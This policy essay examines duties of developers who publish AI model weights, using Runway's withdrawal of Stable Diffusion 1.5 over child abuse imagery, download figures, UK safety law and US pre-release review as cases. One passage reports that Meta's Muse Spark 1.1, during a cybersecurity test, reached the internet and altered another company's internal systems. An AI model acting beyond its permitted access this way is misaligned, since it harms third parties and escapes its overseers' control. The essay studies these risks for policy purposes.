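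Harris and Willner thought that their questions had prompted the removal. In *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), the child safety organisation Thorn describes this as likely but unconfirmed. The timing supports their view, although Runway may also have known that LAION was about to publish its cleaned list.

Harris and Willner reported the other companies' replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024):

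- Hugging Face said that it did not tolerate child sexual abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion. It did not directly explain why it had kept hosting version 1.5, and later said that it had not been the one to remove it.
- Civitai said that it did not know what data the model had learned from, and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.
- Stability AI said that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. In 2022 it had tried to have the same model taken down as its own property.

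Civitai's answer is the hardest to accept because Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published evidence in June 2023 that offenders were using the model.

### Where the model went next

A community account on Hugging Face soon offered the same model, and this copy became very popular. Its page was last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the model.

| Page on Hugging Face | Date | Downloads in the previous month |
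|---|---|---|
| Runway's original | August 2024 | Over 6 million |
| Community copy | April 2025 | 3.77 million |
| Community copy | November 2025 | 2.36 million |

The figures for the copy come from Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing in April and the Hugging Face site in November. They suggest a fall of about 60% from the original's peak, but the withdrawal may have caused little of it. Image generators improved a great deal over those 15 months. Downloads of the same account's copy of a related picture-editing model fell even faster, by about 86% between April and November 2025, although nobody had withdrawn that copy. Many downloads are automatic, so none of these numbers measures how many people use the model.

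The table doesn't include other copies. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, for example, offers a file identical to Runway's and says it preserves the model for purposes such as testing old software. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of that copy.

At least one cloud company, DeepInfra, has switched its customers to a newer model. Its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page says that it now redirects requests for the old model "due to low usage". Customers' software kept working after the switch.

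The withdrawal also left derivative models in place, of which Thiel had estimated there were probably thousands. Thorn reported in November 2024 that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular in dark web communities dedicated to child sexual abuse.

More recent evidence covers a much wider range of misuse. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that major hosting sites ban or restrict, from sexual images to copying copyrighted characters. Of the 22,135 whose base model was listed, 4,812 used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. Few people built on version 2, so most of these were probably based on version 1. The collection runs to May 2026 but includes models from as early as 2022, so it shows what is still available but gives little evidence of what people are building now.

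Deleting a derivative does not necessarily get rid of it either. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models in their collection were still available through an archive after the original sites had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looked at models that users of one online forum had shared through an archive, and found that the original host had deleted 63% of them at least once. It concludes that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

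### Did abuse imagery fall?

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, has seen no overall fall in AI-generated material. In 2025 it identified a record 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than in 2024 (Internet Watch Foundation, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491 (Internet Watch Foundation, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

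Still images may have become less common, however. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 3,443 videos in 2025 and 13 in 2024. If the charity counted both years the same way, subtracting the videos from each year's total leaves roughly 4,600 still images in 2025, down from about 7,000 in 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so someone might credit its withdrawal with this fall of about a third.

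Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have slightly reduced the amount of abuse imagery, but these figures cannot show whether it did. The model was still easy to get in 2025, and offenders who already had it could keep using it after Runway's page disappeared. The obvious alternative explanation for any fall in still images is that offenders switched to video as newer models made it possible. The totals also depend on what the charity's analysts happen to find, and they do not show which model produced each image.

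### Was the withdrawal only symbolic?

Most of the evidence suggests that anyone who wanted the model after August 2024 only had to find another page. In a Hugging Face forum thread started by aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who could not open Runway's page assumed there was a problem with the licence. Another user replied with the name of a copy.

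Kamachee and colleagues make the best case for the other side, arguing that obstacles can reduce harm even when determined people get past them, and that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it pointless to restrict others. This is a good argument for making harmful models harder to find, but it applies less well here because the withdrawal did not make version 1.5 much harder to find.

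Runway's decision might still have mattered if it had persuaded hosting sites to remove the model too, but there is little sign that it did. Thorn found no similar removal by Civitai or GitHub, and Hugging Face allowed the copies to stay. Before the withdrawal, Civitai and Hugging Face had both worked with Thorn to write a paper on preventing this kind of abuse. Thorn cites that paper for the view that sites should take down models capable of producing such material until somebody has made them safer.

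Civitai has been stricter about models designed for abuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and was removing about five to ten models a month. Runway's example cannot have been the reason, because Civitai committed to Thorn's principles in April 2024, before Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5. In May 2025 Civitai also banned models that imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months. Regulations and payment companies seem to have influenced Civitai far more than Runway did.

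Runway could have made its withdrawal more useful by explaining it. A business that read about a "planned deprecation" had no particular reason to stop using its own copy, and the people who uploaded new copies repeated the word "deprecated" on their pages. If Runway had cited the Stanford findings and asked Hugging Face to refuse new uploads of the model, Hugging Face would have found it harder to justify hosting an identical file. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had suggested in December 2023 that sites could recognise misused models by their fingerprints, as they already do with known abuse images. An exact fingerprint would have caught the identical copy, but not the compressed version on the same page.

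Removing the page was still the right decision. It put very little burden on Runway, so under a test like ALARP even a small reduction in misuse would have justified it. For the same reason, it is hard to see why Runway needed eight months, or why the hosting sites left the copies up.

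## What can be required when a release cannot be undone?

A duty to do what is reasonably practicable seems to end once a developer has published a model's weights. Suppose somebody invents a much better safeguard a year after the release. The developer could not have used it before the release and cannot now add it to the copies on other people's computers. The model may cause harm for years without the developer failing to do anything it could have done.

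The developer of a hosted model would have to add the same safeguard unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. Under such a duty, developers that give up control of their models would have to do less than those that keep it.

### Risks outside a duty-holder's control

HSE limits the assessment to risks that duty-holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, through how they run their business. This includes outside events if the duty-holder can reduce the harm they cause. For example, a factory owner cannot stop a river from flooding but can store toxic chemicals above the likely water level.

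By this test, a developer that publishes the weights still has a duty, though a smaller one. It can warn users, stop supplying the old version, publish a safer successor, ask hosting sites to remove copies and help fund defences against misuse. It also cannot claim that it did not foresee people removing the safeguards. HSE expects duty-holders to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

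Most of these measures are cheap enough to pass the test even if they achieve little. Suppose an old model will cause another £40 million of harm, and a safer version would prevent 80% of it if everyone switched. If a warning persuades only the users responsible for 2% of the harm to switch, it still prevents £640,000 of harm, so a developer could hardly refuse to spend £20,000 on it.

Funding defences is harder to fit into HSE's wording. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity at energy grids and nuclear facilities. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including old ones that nobody can update. But a DNA supplier's checks are not part of an AI developer's business, and the article says specialists in each field should lead the work. Governments would probably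 have to require or pay for most of it themselves.

### What a lost retrofit costs

Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm a year for five years. After the first year, somebody finds a safeguard that cuts the harm by 80%. If the model is hosted, the developer adds the safeguard and the total is

10 + 4 × 2 = 18 units.

If the model has open weights and the people misusing it ignore the update, the total harm is 50 units, which is 32 more than if the safeguard could be retrofitted. The difference would be smaller if some of the harm came from careless users who were willing to update. If they caused half the harm, the difference would be 16 units.

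The loss also depends on how long people keep using the model. The table assumes that harm rises and falls with use.

| Use over the five years | Harm if hosted | Harm if open | Cost of the lost retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 18 | 50 | 32 |
| Stays the same for two years, then halves each year | 13.75 | 28.75 | 15 |
| Halves every year | 11.9 | 19.4 | 7.5 |

These differences could decide whether a developer may publish the weights. Suppose preventing each unit of harm is worth £1 million, and the developer would lose £40 million by hosting the model instead of publishing it. Hosting then costs 1.25 times its benefit if use stays the same, 2.7 times in the middle case, and 5.3 times if use halves every year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to host the model in the first case and, narrowly, in the second, but could publish it in the third.

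### How quickly do old models fall out of use?

People adopt new open models quickly. In July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This is weaker evidence of how quickly people stop using old models.

People who rent access to open models can abandon them very quickly. Most of Llama's customers on OpenRouter apparently left over seven months in 2025, a much faster decline than halving every year. But people were still building new models on Llama in 2026.

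Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted longer. It was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face nearly two years after its release, and downloads of the main surviving copy suggest a fall of just over 50% a year after that. The middle row of the table probably matches this history best, although downloads are a poor measure of use and one image model may not be typical.

Harm may also fall more slowly than use. People who want to use a model for abuse have a reason to keep an old one that lacks newer protections, and models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still popular with child abuse offenders in late 2024. A fall in the old model's use can be misleading if the people misusing it have moved to a newer open-weight model. The developer cannot retrofit that model either, so the harm continues. For a developer that publishes a new model every year, the top row may be the best guide to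 the combined effect of its releases.

### Should the duty move to before release?

Developers could be required to show stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model they cannot fix later. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, supports this approach and proposes that developers match the openness of a release to how safe they can show the model to be.

Most models could stay open under this plan, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. Developers might share a more dangerous model only with approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. They could also let researchers experiment with it on a controlled system without giving them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to publish at all. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release,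 clear documentation and telling users about the risks, because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release.

British safety law offers some support for considering, before release, that published weights cannot be retrofitted with new safeguards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells duty-holders choosing between designs to consider the risks over a project's whole life. Hosting a model and publishing its weights can be treated as two designs for the same project. When the developer chooses between them, it knows it will not be able to retrofit the published version, much as an engineer knows that a cramped building will have no room for new safety equipment. That limitation therefore belongs in the assessment, even though nobody yet knows what the future safeguards will be.

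HSE makes an exception where a business could not achieve its essential purpose any other way. A non-profit that exists to publish open models might rely on this exception, but HSE expects such cases to be rare and would still ask how to reduce the risk of the chosen design. A company that hosts some models and publishes others would struggle to make the same argument.

HSE recognises that people dread long-term or irreversible effects, but it asks duty-holders to give extra weight only to accidents that could kill many people at once. Duty-holders take other public concerns, including irreversibility, into account when regulations or official guidance require it. A government that wanted a stricter test for irreversible releases would therefore have to write one.

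*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a mistake by the company running the test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after opening the model to the public. It could still restrict Muse Spark 1.1 then, but it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and a similar discovery four weeks after that release would come too late to restrict the model. MacCarthy concludes that Meta should test 1.2 just as rigorously as 1.1, though the reasoning above implies that it should test 1.2 more rigorously.

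The best reply is that a cautious developer may give up the benefits of openness without making anybody safer. Özcan and colleagues' own evidence supports this. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and judged that it might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on a general measure of ability, which did not test dangerous knowledge. If another developer will publish a similar model within weeks, keeping the first one closed prevents much less than 32 units of harm. A duty before release therefore needs to cover every developer of highly capable models, which no single country can easily arrange.

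Developers could also object that nobody can put a value on safeguards that do not exist yet. This objection is weaker. About a year after its first classifier system, Anthropic published one that uses much less compute, so it is reasonable to assume that better safeguards will appear during a model's life. The developer can try several values, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

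### Can the duty pass to those who still have control?

Hosting sites and cloud companies still control their own copies of a model, and MacCarthy argues that US law could regulate these companies. Under this approach, the government would ban any model that failed a safety assessment, and Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop offering it.

The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy replies that the same objection is made to gun bans, yet countries that adopted them have become safer, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse imagery even though they can't catch everyone. A banned model might remain available on obscure sites, but ordinary companies would not want it. The copyright comparison slightly weakens the argument, since pirated films are still easy to find. But most people cannot run the largest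 models at home, so removing them from cloud services would be a more serious obstacle.

Governments can already get a hosted model taken offline quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No such order could withdraw weights that have already been published. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

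Even some opponents of export controls agree that the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes this view, and also argues that the US should abandon controls that do not work and keep a healthy mix of open and closed models.

This approach has a serious weakness if it replaces the developer's duty, because a developer could then reduce its own responsibilities by publishing the weights and leaving the consequences to others. Hosts usually know less about a model's dangers than the developer does, and copies on private computers have no host at all. In the example, the loss would fall from 32 units to 16 if hosts carrying half of the harmful use added the new safeguard and the people misusing the model did not move to another host. MacCarthy accepts that services outside US jurisdiction are a problem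 and hopes for cooperation with China.

Requirements can apply to both developers and hosts. MacCarthy would also require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish their weights. That seems right, because developers can do the most before release and hosts the most after it.

### A British offence for people who keep or host a model

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further than a rule for hosts. Under section 72, it is an offence in England and Wales to make, possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. This includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should include a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Similar sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

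A developer cannot delete a file from somebody's laptop, but this law can make it a crime to keep the file there. People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

A hosting site does not commit the offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. A site that ignored a warning from a developer or a child protection charity could therefore lose this protection. UK nationals and companies can also commit the offence abroad, though foreign hosting sites may be harder to prosecute.

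The offence did not take effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only certain provisions began on 29 June. The sections on image generators were still not in force as of 25 August.

The Act also deals with nudification tools. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

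Section 72 would probably not cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, because nobody made that model to create abuse images, but it would cover a derivative trained for that purpose. This limit makes the law workable, since a tool made for child abuse has almost no legitimate users. Banning possession of an ordinary language model because its refusals had become outdated would make criminals of hospitals, researchers and hobbyists. Rules for hosts suit general-purpose models better than rules for everyone with a copy. The EU is similarly cautious, and accepts in recital 12 that what a company can reasonably correct depends on how it released the system.

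### The case against a special duty

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would give up large benefits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early limits on the models themselves (Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). They say open models increase competition and strengthen cyber-defence, and that a few closed developers could otherwise dominate the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve security and speed up innovation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says they lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

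An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build advanced models from scratch. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these organisations would turn to Chinese models, and the world might be no safer.

ALARP would give these benefits too little weight, because it leaves out other people's financial losses, such as those of a university that could no longer use a model. The benefits are a good argument against banning open weights but a poor one against lesser duties, because a developer can test a model thoroughly, publish it, warn users about later discoveries and offer a safer successor without any loss to the university.

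A stronger argument is that a particular model adds little risk to what is already available. If an equally dangerous model is already public and nobody can recall it, releasing another may well make little difference. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan and colleagues explain that the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and published the weights.

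Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this standard keeps changing. Suppose each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last. Every developer could truthfully say that it had not added substantially to the risk, but after ten releases the newest model would be about 63% more dangerous than the original. The comparison also leaves out retrofits. Hosted models may get better safeguards next year, so an open model that is no more dangerous than they are today could be much more dangerous than they are by then.

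A fixed limit on risk would stop it from gradually rising, though somebody would have to choose the limit. Without one, developers could at least compare a new model with the hosted models expected a year or two after its release, using a cautious guess about how much those models' safeguards will have improved.

### Open weights and the American review

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, following an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before the public gets it, and the government tests the model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. MacCarthy thinks the review is voluntary "in name only", since a company that refused might face export controls.

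The review leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Gao says government advisers told companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that open models would be exempt for now.

The details are uncertain because the White House has not published the rules. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. MacCarthy thinks it seems to include Chinese models as well. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unresolved.

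A separate exemption for open models makes a difference only when an open model is powerful enough to need a review, because a threshold based on ability would already leave out the weaker ones. The exemption is still understandable, since the review concentrates on the most capable models and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones.

The exemption of American open-weight models from White House review may not last. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the plan, that open models could face review later if their abilities jump. Review would help if the government could test a new model before release. If the jump were discovered only after release, review would come too late to change the copies people had already downloaded.

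Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would show the government what a determined attacker could do with the weights while the developer could still decide not to publish them. Some people think that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards, and this kind of test answers them better than MacCarthy does. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the protections of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning the models or training another model to imitate them. This is true but not entirely convincing, since the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them.

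In terms of retrofitting, the exemption is backwards. If a review misses a weakness in a hosted model, the developer can still add a classifier or switch the model off, but with open weights, the weeks before release are the last time anyone can change every copy.
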